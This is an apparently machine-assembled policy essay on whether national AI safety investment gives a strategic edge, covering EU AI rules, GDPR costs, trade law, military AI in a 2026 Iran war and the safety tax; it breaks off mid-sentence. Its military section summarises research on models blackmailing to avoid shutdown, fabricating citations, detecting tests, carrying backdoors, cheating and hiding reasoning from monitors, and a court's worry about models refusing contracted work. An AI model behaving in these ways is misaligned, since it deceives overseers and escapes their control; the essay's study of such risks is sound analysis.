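The EU exported about €530 billion of goods to the United States in 2024, so an extra tariff of one percentage point would cost roughly €5.3 billion a year at that level of trade, or six times the Google fine. American buyers would pay part of this, but European carmakers and chemical companies would also pay part, even though the rule doesn't benefit them.

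Most of this anger concerns competition law. Jacob Helberg, a US under secretary of state, blamed the EU's Digital Markets Act for "90 percent of issues" in cooperation with Europe on AI. The AI Act has drawn less of it, though Kraus reports that Washington lobbied against that too. Funding a testing laboratory carries much less of this risk because a laboratory doesn't impose fines.

### Who copied it

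The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) set high expectations for the spread of EU rules abroad. *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* (2026), by the American think tank ITIF, cites a study that found strong signs of European privacy standards spreading to other countries as governments tried to keep access to the EU market. ITIF considers this coercive and objects that the people affected had no vote on the rules.

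Fewer governments have followed the AI Act, and some of those that did wrote much lighter rules. South Korea's AI law took effect in January 2026 and, like the EU's, places extra duties on AI in sensitive areas such as health care and hiring. But its maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), while the EU can fine a company up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for a banned practice. Vietnam's parliament passed a law in December 2025 that also sorts AI systems by risk.

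Other governments have been more reluctant to regulate AI. Japan's 2025 law promotes AI research and use and imposes no fines. Canada's bill on "high-impact" AI lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025. Britain kept delaying its AI bill. Colorado passed one of the main American state AI laws in 2024, but a year later the governor who had signed it supported a federal moratorium on such laws.

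Siegmann and Anderljung were right that the US federal government was unlikely to copy the EU's AI rules and that countries that trade heavily with Europe were more likely to, though Japan is an exception. They warned that such cases are hard to interpret because two governments facing the same problem may write similar laws independently.

Kamath and Teevan argue in *Beyond the 'Brussels effect'* that the EU should now develop standards jointly with countries such as India, Brazil and Japan. That might preserve more of Europe's influence than waiting for others to copy EU rules. But it would also give the partners a say in the standards, so European firms would have less of a head start.

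### Can strict rules make firms stronger?

A strict law could help the country that passes it by pushing firms to improve, even if no other country copies it. Economists call this the Porter hypothesis, after the business scholar Michael Porter. In *Toward a New Conception of the Environment-Competitiveness Relationship*, Porter and van der Linde (1995) argued that pollution often means a firm is wasting materials. They said a well-designed rule makes managers look for the waste, and the savings can exceed the cost of complying. One of their examples was the defence company Raytheon, which had to stop cleaning circuit boards with chemicals that damage the ozone layer. It found a reusable cleaner that improved quality and lowered costs.

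Palmer, Oates and Portney asked in *Tightening Environmental Standards* (1995) why profitable firms would need a government to show them how to save money. They asked environmental managers at several companies that Porter and van der Linde had cited. The managers agreed that some rules had paid for themselves, but said regulation as a whole had been a significant net cost.

Later researchers distinguished a weak form of the hypothesis, in which regulation causes some innovation, from a strong form, in which the innovation is worth more to firms than the regulation costs them. Only the strong form would give a country's firms an advantage.

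The weak form has reasonable support. *Environmental Regulation and Innovation* (Jaffe and Palmer, 1997) compared American manufacturing industries over time and found that a 1 per cent rise in the cost of complying with pollution rules led to about 0.15 per cent more spending on research and development. It found no clear effect on patents, so the extra research may have produced little. *The Porter Hypothesis at 20* (Ambec, Cohen, Elgie and colleagues, 2013) reviewed two decades of studies and found fairly clear evidence for the weak form and mixed evidence for the strong one.

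In *The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Competitiveness* (2017), Dechezleprêtre and Sato concluded that environmental rules lead to cleaner technology, but that the benefits don't appear large enough to cover firms' costs. The rules did a small amount of harm to trade, jobs and productivity, mostly in industries that use a lot of energy or pollute heavily. In *The Impact of Environmental Regulation on Firm and Country Competitiveness* (2018), Cohen and Tubb combined 103 studies and found that the most common result was no statistically significant effect on competitiveness. Positive results were more likely in studies of whole countries or regions than in studies of individual firms.

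That last finding slightly supports the case for national advantage, because a country can gain when new firms replace old ones. But pollution is easier to regulate well than AI, because an inspector can measure the sulphur coming out of a chimney and let the factory decide how to reduce it. AI regulators have few measures that good, so they often require procedures and documents, which give engineers less freedom to find a cheaper solution.

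Porter and van der Linde also thought a country's firms would gain most if its rules anticipated those that other countries would later adopt. Firms that adapted early could then sell their solutions abroad. For European AI companies, that advantage now depends on other countries introducing strict rules after all.

### What data protection law cost

The GDPR is the closest precedent for the AI Act, and economists have measured its effects since it took effect in May 2018.

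*The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2021) compares venture investment in the EU and the United States before and after the regulation took effect. The number of European deals fell by about a quarter relative to American ones. Some of the money may have moved to the United States, which would make the gap larger than Europe's own loss. The gap is still the relevant measure for a state that cares about its lead over a rival.

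Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. They concluded that the GDPR caused about a third of available apps to leave the store, and that the number of new apps halved in the following quarters. Using a model of how developers and users behave, they estimated that users' long-run benefit from apps fell by about a third. This estimate excludes any gains from better privacy.

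Large technology suppliers gained market share when the EU began enforcing the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, tracked the outside technology, such as advertising and analytics tools, on more than 27,000 websites. In the week after enforcement began, websites used 15 per cent fewer suppliers for EU visitors. They were more likely to drop small suppliers, so market concentration rose by 17 per cent, mostly to the benefit of Google and Facebook. The overall effect had faded by the end of 2018 but persisted in advertising, the category that regulators watched most closely.

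In *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance*, Peukert, Bechtold, Batikas and colleagues (2022) found the Brussels effect in data on more than 110,000 websites. Even sites that the GDPR did not legally bind cut their use of outside technology. Google, an American company, lost less than its competitors and gained market share, which made it one of the main beneficiaries of the EU's influence abroad.

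The AI Act could have a similar effect if compliance has a large fixed cost. A €1 million bill for documentation is 10 per cent of revenue for a company that earns €10 million, but only 0.01 per cent for one that earns €10 billion. The Omnibus reduces this burden somewhat. Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that simpler documentation and lower fines, previously reserved for small firms, now also apply to companies with fewer than 750 employees that stay within certain financial limits.

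### What this says about research funding

None of these studies measured the effect of funding safety research, so the GDPR's costs are not an argument against funding it. The GDPR's spread also doesn't show that a country with a good AI laboratory will set global rules. The EU had a large market and a law with heavy fines, and a laboratory doesn't give a country either of these.

Research can still make a rule cheaper to follow. Companies waited for AI Act standards that engineers were still writing. Better methods for measuring robustness or bias might have made those standards ready sooner, although funding alone wouldn't have settled disagreements in the committees. In 2022, Siegmann and Anderljung recommended that the AI field invest in research on robustness, transparency and human oversight so that the EU's standards would work.

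Research that clarifies unclear requirements could save companies considerable money. If 2,000 companies each spend €100,000 working out what a requirement means, they spend €200 million in total. A €20 million research programme that removed a fifth of that work would save €40 million, twice its cost. Foreign companies selling in Europe would also save, so most of the benefit might go outside Europe.

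### Whose test counts at the border

Under the AI Act, most makers of stand-alone high-risk systems, such as recruitment software, can do their own conformity assessment before selling the product. AI in many medical devices needs approval from an outside body. The Act allows bodies based outside the EU to do this work only if their country has an agreement with the EU.

Under these mutual recognition agreements, each country usually keeps its own rules but accepts tests done in the other. A British laboratory could then test a device against EU requirements, and a French hospital could buy it without a second test. Countries can also accept each other's rules as equivalent, but this is much harder to negotiate.

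A company that pays $200,000 for a test in each of five countries spends $1 million. If the five countries agree to accept one test, it spends $200,000. Every firm in those countries gets the same saving, so the advantage is over firms in countries outside the agreement.

The EU has not accepted product certificates from British bodies since 2021 because it has no mutual recognition agreement with Britain, although Britain still accepts many goods with the CE mark, which shows that a product meets EU rules. A British body therefore can't approve medical AI for sale in France, even if it is the best in the world at assessing it. For British exporters of AI assurance, an agreement with the EU could be worth more than another research grant.

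Agreements to accept another country's product tests don't always work. The EU and the United States signed one in 1998 that covered areas including telecommunications equipment, electrical safety and medical devices. The telecommunications part worked, but the parts on electrical safety and medical devices never operated as planned, because regulators had trouble accepting foreign bodies' judgement. AI regulators have even less shared experience. A more modest approach is to compare frameworks, as NIST and Singapore did in 2023 when they published a guide to where their voluntary AI frameworks overlap. This helps companies avoid repeating work, but neither government has to accept the other's tests.

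### When a safety rule is a trade barrier

World trade law limits how far a government can write tests that favour its own firms. The limits come mainly from the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, which covers rules for goods. A government may set rules to protect health, safety or national security, but they may not treat imports worse than similar domestic products or restrict trade more than their purpose requires. It should also base its rules on international standards where suitable ones exist.

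In 2009 the United States banned flavoured cigarettes, including clove cigarettes, which came mostly from Indonesia, but exempted menthol cigarettes, which American firms made. Indonesia won its case at the World Trade Organization in 2012. The judges accepted that the ban protected young people's health, but ruled that it could not exempt a similar domestic product. By analogy, a country could lose a case over an AI test that improves safety if the test exempts a domestic product with the same fault.

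In the other case, the EU allowed only one European species of fish to be sold as "sardines". Peru challenged the rule, citing an international food standard that also allowed names such as "Peruvian sardines", and won in 2002. A state that helps write an international AI standard therefore gets some legal protection, because a national rule that follows the standard is harder to challenge.

The protection has limits. Many companies sell AI as an online service, and the trade rules for services cover technical standards in less detail. Enforcement is also slow and uncertain. After losing the clove case, the United States kept its ban and settled with Indonesia two years later. The World Trade Organization's appeal body stopped hearing cases in December 2019 because the United States had blocked the appointment of new judges, so a losing government could then appeal to a body that could not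 rule.

Measures that restrict trade can also hurt the country that adopts them. Aaronson (2025), in *The Dangers of AI Nationalism and Beggar-Thy-Neighbour Policies*, examines how governments favour their own AI industries through subsidies, limits on data and export controls. She finds that such policies appear to help countries that already have the largest technology firms, and argues that they reduce trust between nations. She acknowledges that her cases are selective, so they show how the damage can happen but not how often.

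Restrictions on moving data between countries can make AI less reliable, because developers need data from many countries to build systems that work for different kinds of people. The GDPR lets personal data flow freely only to places whose protection the EU considers adequate, and by 2024 the EU had approved 15. China restricted exports of "important data" without defining the term clearly, and EU officials warned that the confusion could drive investment away. A hospital AI system trained only on local patients may meet every local rule and still fail more often on patients from elsewhere, which would make it harder to export.

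## Dependable AI in military and security use

Reliable AI could help a country's armed forces even if nobody abroad bought it or copied the rules behind it. Commanders who know when a system works and when it fails can put it into service sooner, use it for more jobs, and avoid using it where it would do harm.

The US AI Action Plan of July 2025 makes this argument in a passage that CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025) reprints with comments. Engineers often can't explain why a model gave a particular answer, so they have trouble predicting what it will do next. According to the plan, this "can make it challenging to use advanced AI in defense". The country could use AI more fully in high-stakes security work "if we make fundamental breakthroughs on these research problems", which are interpretability (understanding what happens inside a model), control (keeping a system within limits even if it misbehaves)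 and robustness against attack. Under the plan, DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, would lead a programme on them with CAISI and the National Science Foundation.

### When using AI pays

Let *p* be the chance that a system gives the right answer, *B* the gain when it does, and *L* the loss when it doesn't. Using it pays if *pB* is larger than (1 − *p*)*L*, which means

*p* > *L*/(*B* + *L*)

If a wrong answer does nine times as much harm as a right one does good, the system has to be right more than 90 per cent of the time to produce a net benefit.

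Suppose a vehicle-recognition system is right 95 per cent of the time in clear weather and 60 per cent in bad weather, and that half of all days are clear. Its average accuracy is 77.5 per cent, so a commander who knows only the average should leave it switched off. Test results for each kind of weather make the same software useful, because the commander can then use it on clear days. They also protect a commander who would otherwise have trusted the system every day and lost more from its mistakes than he gained.

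The accuracy of real military AI systems varies widely. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data on the Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for combining intelligence and choosing targets. Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, and its accuracy fell below 30 per cent in conditions such as bad weather. Bloomberg published those figures in 2024, and the system has probably improved since. In 2021, an experimental Air Force targeting system was right about 25 per cent of the time in real conditions, although its confidence score was 90 per cent.

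### Failures that tests may miss

CNAS's *Off Target* (2026), a working paper by Caleb Withers, Jay Kim and Ethan Chiu, gives two older examples of harm from unreliable automation. In 1991 a software timing error caused a Patriot air-defence battery to miss an incoming Scud missile, which killed 28 American soldiers in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. In 2003 Patriot systems shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three allied service members.

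Failures like these led to decades of investment in testing, which has worked reasonably well for conventional software because engineers can trace the rules it follows. They can't do this for a neural network, which learns its behaviour from data.

The paper focuses mainly on misalignment, where a system has learned the wrong goal. In one experiment, researchers trained an agent to reach a coin that was always at the right-hand end of an obstacle course. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went right. A more capable agent would only have reached the wrong place faster. The agent looked perfect in training, so it would have passed ordinary tests. A military system might similarly learn to win battles in exercises without learning to avoid escalating a war.

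Most of the paper's evidence comes from AI developers' own experiments:

- In a simulated company, leading models regularly blackmailed an executive to avoid being shut down. Critics called the set-up unrealistic, and the Anthropic researchers who ran it partly agreed.
- In conversations resembling real use, OpenAI's GPT-5 sometimes made up facts and citations even though its own written reasoning contradicted them.
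- In some evaluations, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 indicated more than 80 per cent of the time that it might be taking a test. The figure for the previous model was under 10 per cent. When Anthropic suppressed the parts of the model linked to this awareness, it misbehaved more.
- Anthropic researchers deliberately trained models to behave well until they met a particular trigger. The models passed standard safety evaluations, and further safety training didn't remove the hidden behaviour.

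These models are now old, but some newer ones still cheated in more than half of cases in Gray Swan's December 2026 tests.

CNAS expects misalignment to be more likely in war, where conditions are unfamiliar and enemies try to deceive the system. Military work also sometimes requires authorised secrecy and deception, while developers mostly train models to be honest and helpful. CNAS singles out two failures because they may be impossible to reverse. A model with strong hacking skills could copy itself to outside computers, and a model that helps build its successor could pass on its faults.

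The recommendations mostly concern testing and buying. Security agencies should build test environments that closely imitate their real networks, partly because there has been little research on whether military settings change how models behave. They should also run exercises in which testers play a model working against its operators, to see whether the safeguards catch it. Agencies should consider buying from at least two independent developers, so that a hidden fault in one model doesn't affect every system. Developers could use cryptography to prove how they trained a model without revealing trade secrets. Federal research agencies should fund alignment work that companies neglect.

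Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and monitors can sometimes catch a plan to deceive by reading it. If the government rejects models whose reasoning looks bad, developers may train them to hide that reasoning without stopping the bad behaviour.

A defence ministry can keep the results of such tests secret, so it should keep more of the benefit than a laboratory that publishes everything. But the paper doesn't measure how much sooner any military could use AI as a result. It says that the main limit until now has been models' capabilities, and predicts that trust will become the limit as models improve. That prediction is plausible, but the war with Iran suggests that militaries may use AI before they trust it.

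### Speed in the war with Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. According to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 within 38 days. The US military's Maven system combined and ranked intelligence from many sources, with help from Anthropic's Claude. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the operation as head of US Central Command, said AI had cut some processes from hours or days to seconds.

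AI also helped protect American crews. The head of Air Force Special Operations Command said threat warnings now reached cockpits in two or three seconds, down from 20 or 30 minutes.

RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* notes that the United States had not carried out precision strikes at this rate in its modern history, and that AI seems to have made it possible. AI's share of the increase is hard to determine because the rate also depends on how many aircraft and missiles are within range. Still, the United States greatly sped up its strikes without solving the interpretability and control problems that the Action Plan describes.

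The speed of the strikes did not clearly win the war. Cooper said that American forces achieved their military objectives in less than 40 days, and by July he had reportedly told the Pentagon that he had mostly run out of targets. But *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that Iran was still attacking American forces and oil tankers in November. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a former US official, thinks leaders have confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory.

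### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Most of the dead were children, and counts range from 156 in O'Connor's report to 182 in Iranian state media.

The school stood on land that had once belonged to a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. A wall separated it from the compound by 2016, and the school had its own website. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*, drawing on Bloomberg's account of an unpublished Pentagon investigation, reports that an American analyst noticed some of the changes as early as 2019. But the analyst recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the main targeting database, which still listed the location as a military site.

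The military had another chance to catch the mistake. Cohen reports in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that military databases carried warnings that intelligence on possible targets was badly out of date. Two of Cohen's sources said senior commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency".

Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that, according to officials, some Central Command staff relied too heavily on Maven because they expected it to point out old or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Officials also blamed the rush to finalise targets and cuts to the staff who work on protecting civilians.

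EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) adds that, according to Bloomberg, Maven recommended the school as a target. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, so parts of the story come from unnamed officials.

| Question | Answer so far | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Did the United States hit the school? | Yes | Strong; early military reviews pointed to this |
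| Was the intelligence out of date? | Yes | Strong; several separate reports agree |
| Did commanders bypass warnings? | Reportedly | Unnamed sources |
| Did staff rely too much on Maven? | Reportedly | Unnamed officials; Palantir denies that its software was at fault |
| Did Maven recommend the school? | Reportedly | One news account; no official finding published |
| Did AI decide to strike by itself? | Nothing suggests it | Cooper says humans make the final decisions |

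A tool that compared recent satellite images with the old database record might have prevented the strike, but a better language model relying on the same database would not have. After the strike, Palantir built tools to recheck the intelligence behind each target and flag inconsistencies, according to a source in Bloomberg's report. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on civilian harm, told Newsweek that militaries don't get features like this because they rarely ask for them.

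More human checking would also have been feasible. Half an hour on each of 1,000 targets comes to 500 hours, which 63 analysts could finish in one eight-hour shift. Planners could have started the checks before the war. But checks help only if commanders act on the results, and in this case commanders reportedly ignored warnings they already had.

The strike doesn't seem to have made the Pentagon more cautious about adopting AI. Soon afterwards, Deputy Defence Secretary Steve Feinberg signed a memo that made Maven an official programme and pushed every branch of the armed forces to adopt it by September. The harm to the United States may be largely diplomatic, since a UN-backed mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime.

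In another incident that spring, the AI itself was clearly wrong. Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, citing CNN, reports that an analyst at US Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about the cargo of a Chinese ship in the Middle East. The chatbot wrongly identified the cargo as parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI to format the findings as a standard intelligence report, which made them look more trustworthy than they were. Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship and aircraft were in the air when officials looked more closely and found the mistake.

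More reliable AI would have helped here, because the error began with the chatbot. Requiring analysts to label AI-assisted findings and check them against the original documents might also have stopped it, at much lower cost than a research programme.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A developer's caution can also cost it military business. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. In March the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, designated the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued, saying the decision had cost it billions of dollars in business. Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that a federal appeals court in Washington ruled for the Pentagon on 25 September, by two votes to one. In August a judge in San Francisco had struck down a parallel designation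 made under a different law. In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the Washington case, according to The Next Web.

The dispute was mainly about limits on use, which are different from technical reliability. A limit on use is a supplier's ban on a task, however well the model could do it. Reliability is how often the model does a permitted task correctly. A model can be reliable or unreliable however many limits it has.

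The appeals judges worried more about what Anthropic might do than about how often Claude made errors. Associated Press' *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) reports that the majority thought the Pentagon had reasonably feared that Anthropic might alter Claude's design so that it wouldn't do work the contract allowed. The ruling therefore shows that a company can lose government customers by setting limits, but it offers little evidence on whether a government gains from paying for better tests.

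The distinction isn't perfect, though. The majority also raised the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation. To a commander, a model that stops halfway through a mission has failed, whether the cause is a software bug or the supplier's policy. Anthropic defended its limit on autonomous weapons partly by arguing that AI isn't yet reliable enough for them.

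Some safety research could ease the Pentagon's fear that a model will unexpectedly refuse a request, by letting the government verify how a developer trained the model and check that nobody has altered it since. Better tests still couldn't settle whether the company or the government should decide what the model is for.

The Pentagon also seems to have found Claude useful during the dispute. Fortune (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that American forces used it in the attack on Iran even though President Trump had told agencies to stop doing business with Anthropic.

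### How urgency lowers the standard

A military that wants to adopt AI quickly may decide that waiting for safer systems is too risky. The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy, quoted by CNAS, says that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

This follows from the arithmetic of using AI. If holding back also has a cost, *D*, because an enemy gains ground in the meantime, using the system pays when

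*p* > (*L* − *D*)/(*B* + *L*)

In the earlier example, a right answer gained 1 and a wrong one lost 9, so the system had to be right more than 90 per cent of the time to be worth using. If not using it loses 4, the threshold falls to 50 per cent. The system is no safer, but it is now worth using even if almost half of its answers are wrong. If officials exaggerate the loss from waiting, they will use systems that do more harm than good.

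*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), from the AI Now Institute, argues that technologists are already replacing strict safety standards for defence systems with looser ones of their own. Engineers still judge defence systems by the levels of risk set in the first risk analyses of nuclear systems, during the Cold War, but there are no agreed levels for AI. In the institute's view, technologists justify putting untested AI systems into service with an unproven story about an arms race and speculation about human extinction. If that is right, public money for AI safety could weaken national security by helping the looser standards replace the strict ones.

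The Minab strike fits part of this argument, since officials blamed both haste and ignored warnings. But those failures involved old intelligence and military procedure, and nothing in the reporting links them to the AI safety field. Many security specialists share the concern about risk. In a survey for the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), most respondents put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above what they would tolerate to keep pursuing global AI leadership. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, supported the survey.

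If urgency leads commanders to use AI whether or not it is dependable, better safety research won't bring adoption forward by much. It will mainly reduce mistakes, which is still valuable but gives a smaller lead over rivals than the Action Plan implies.

### Do other militaries wait?

Rivals show little sign of waiting until AI is reliable before using it. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that Israel, Russia and Ukraine had made AI part of their operations before the Iran war. CNAS reports that China's military wants to use large language models throughout its command and intelligence systems. CNAS also cites a 2024 study of how Chinese experts view the technical obstacles to AI in warfare, but experts' concerns do not necessarily mean that the military is waiting.

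The best evidence that unreliability limits the military use of AI comes from Ukraine. Every Ukrainian drone company that spoke to Air Force Times leaves the final decision to strike to a human operator. Ihor Matviyuk, director of one such company, Aero Center, said automatic targeting catches fewer than half of the targets on the front because the rest are camouflaged. He also wants to avoid hitting civilians.

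These companies use AI to help operators, and Matviyuk expects drones to need people less and less. He thinks automatic targeting already works for large offensives against targets in the open. But the companies don't give AI the one task where a mistake kills the wrong person, and that is where more dependable AI would most clearly let a military do something it can't do now.

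## What safety costs, and how much of the gain leaks to rivals

A country that pays to make AI dependable can still fall behind its rivals, even if the AI is useful to armies, banks and hospitals. The work takes money, time and computing power that developers could have spent on more capable models, a tradeoff called the safety tax. If the work succeeds, rivals may copy the result for free.

### What a test costs

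In 2024, safety testing looked cheap compared with training. Wilson (2024), in *The US Can Win Without Compromising AI Safety*, estimated that a good set of tests before release would cost about $235,000. That would have added 0.12 per cent to the estimated $191 million Google spent training its Gemini model, and 0.3 per cent to the roughly $78 million OpenAI spent training GPT-4. Wilson worked for the Center for AI Policy, an American group that wanted compulsory testing and expected it to cost less than 0.5 per cent of training costs. She concluded that there was no trade-off between safety and American primacy.

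Both numbers are now out of date. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) put the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. They expect the largest training runs to pass $1 billion by 2027 if costs keep growing about 3.5-fold a year. Thorough testing also costs more than Wilson's figure. IFP estimates that CAISI needs $13.7 million a year to monitor the field and run evaluations, plus further money to develop those evaluations. If the $13.7 million paid for tests of ten major models, each would cost almost $1.4 million, which is six times Wilson's figure but still less than 0.3 per cent of a $500 million training run.

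American developers have also begun to accept such tests without a law requiring them. Carvao (2026) reports in *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington* that CAISI announced agreements in May 2026 with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before release.

Wilson was right that the testers' bill is small, but it is the smallest part of the cost of safety. A developer that expects a new model to earn $300 million a month and delays its release by two months gives up as much as $600 million, about 2,500 times the cost of Wilson's tests. Some customers will buy later, so the real loss is probably smaller, unless a competitor releases a similar model in the meantime and keeps those customers.

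Staff also cost more than tests. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), research staff account for a quarter to a half of the cost of developing a frontier model. If a tenth of them worked on safety, a $1 billion programme would give up $25 million to $50 million worth of capability research.

Safety research also uses computing power. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) assumes that a developer at full speed uses 50 per cent of its computing power for research on better models, 45 per cent for customers and 5 per cent for safety. In 2023 OpenAI pledged a much larger share, 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then, to research on aligning superintelligence. A group of scientists later called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use.

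How much a larger safety share delays AI development depends on who gives up the computing power. In Gan's model, the speed of research rises with the square root of the computing power behind it. If a developer raised safety's share of its computing power from 5 to 20 per cent by cutting capability research from 50 to 35 per cent, an 18-month push towards expert-level AI would take about 20 months. If customers gave up the computing power instead, there would be no delay. In one version, customers lose 11.5 per cent of the services they would have had during the push, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 per cent. The 75 per cent comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan doesn't treat it as an estimate. Still, the choice between delay and reduced services is real, and a government that fears losing a race would rather reduce services, even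 though the customers include its own hospitals and banks.

Larger estimates of the tax often measure the cost of regulation, not research funding. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites a 2021 estimate that complying with the EU's AI Act could make up 17 per cent of the cost of an AI system, and a later estimate that compliance could cost up to €400,000 for some types of system. OpenAI has warned that even modest compliance requirements could "undermine our national security" by slowing progress. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes this warning and disputes it.

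### Does safety training make models worse?

Making a model safer can also reduce its performance. *Safety Tax* (2025) describes experiments on reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Training the models to reason had made them more willing to help with harmful requests. Further training on safe answers largely fixed this but lowered their scores on reasoning tests. The experiments compared two sets of training examples, and the set that restored safety better also lowered reasoning scores more.

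*SAVeR²* (2026) gives this kind of tax an exact definition. If a model's reasoning score is *J*<sub>0</sub> before safety training and *J*<sub>1</sub> afterwards, the tax is

*J*<sub>0</sub> − *J*<sub>1</sub>

whenever *J*<sub>1</sub> is lower, and zero otherwise. A model that falls from 70 to 63 per cent has paid 7 points.

Much of that loss seems avoidable. The safety examples usually come from people or other models, so they don't resemble the model's own reasoning. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tests a way of rewriting the examples to match that reasoning. Compared with ordinary training on the same material, average reasoning accuracy was 30.2 per cent higher with one set of examples and 21.2 per cent higher with another, and the models were just as safe. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large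 Language Models* (2025) describes earlier methods that reduced the loss, but none that removed it completely.

If researchers can lower the safety tax, a state can fund them to make its developers faster at any given level of safety. If the tax were fixed, a state that insisted on safety would always be slower. However, developers in other countries can also read the published research and use it to lower their own tax.

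### When the tax is negative

Safety work sometimes improves the product. In 2022 OpenAI trained a small language model on people's ratings of its answers. This technique, reinforcement learning from human feedback, came out of research on making AI follow human intentions. Evaluators preferred the model's answers to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger, and the technique later made ChatGPT possible. The *Comprehensive Survey* cites research in which the technique made models worse at translation and reading comprehension, but most customers evidently accepted that trade-off.

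Training today's coding agents not to cheat makes them both safer and more useful, because an agent that fakes a passing test gives its customer broken software.

Self-driving cars show that the same product can have both a negative and a positive safety tax. People won't buy a car that drives well but crashes often, so a company has to invest in safety to sell one. But once the car exists, letting it drive on city streets as well as motorways makes it more useful but makes any given level of safety harder to reach.

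When safety work carries a negative tax, developers have strong reasons to do it themselves, as Tsoy's model of market incentives also suggests, so government funding adds less. Public money adds more where safety costs the developer something, but the sceptics' objection has force in those cases.

### The original race model

Bengio and colleagues report that countries may have to choose between advancing their own AI and taking safety measures that slow it down, particularly if they think other countries aren't taking comparable measures, but they don't quantify this. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) asserts that ignoring safety makes advanced AI faster and easier to build, so the least careful developer may build it first. Economists and political scientists have tried to work out when that would happen.

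The best-known model of the trade-off between safety and winning is *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and each team chooses a level of safety, *q*, between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner then succeeds with probability *q* and otherwise causes a disaster that is equally bad for every team.

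A team gets 1 if its own project succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival succeeds, where *e* measures how much the teams dislike each other's success. When *e* = 1, a rival's success is as bad for a team as a disaster.

In the simplest version, nobody knows how capable anyone is. If a team cuts its safety slightly, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by *μ*, and winning rather than losing is worth *eq*. But with *n* equal teams it would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case it has only made a disaster more likely. The two effects balance when *eq*/*μ* = 1/*n*, which gives

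*q* = *μ*/(*en*)

up to a maximum of 1. With two teams that regard losing as a disaster, and *μ* = 1, each chooses a safety level of one half. The AI then causes a disaster half the time.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when *μ* = 1:

| Teams | Enmity (*e*) | Nobody knows any capabilities | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
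|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

More enmity makes a disaster more likely in every version, and adding teams also does so in these examples. Surprisingly, knowledge is dangerous too, because a team that learns it is weak, or that a rival is close behind, has a stronger reason to cut corners.

In the race model, when all teams know each other's capabilities, the leading team's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity between teams, *e*. With an enmity of 0.5, a team that is 0.1 ahead chooses a safety level of only 0.2, while a team that is 0.5 ahead can be completely safe. A larger lead therefore allows more safety, whereas advocates of national investment in safety claim nearly the opposite, that safety will create a lead. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a 2026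 set of proposals for the United States, follows the logic of the race model when it recommends extending the American lead over China partly to gain more time to manage risks.

The model's weak point is its scoring rule, which subtracts safety from capability. This assumes that any added safety slows a team down, so the model can't be used to test whether a safety tax exists. If safety work made the product better, as training on human feedback did, a team could be careful and still win.

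### Subsidising computing power

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, treat the tax as something that can vary. Each developer buys computing power and divides it between performance and safety. The two are

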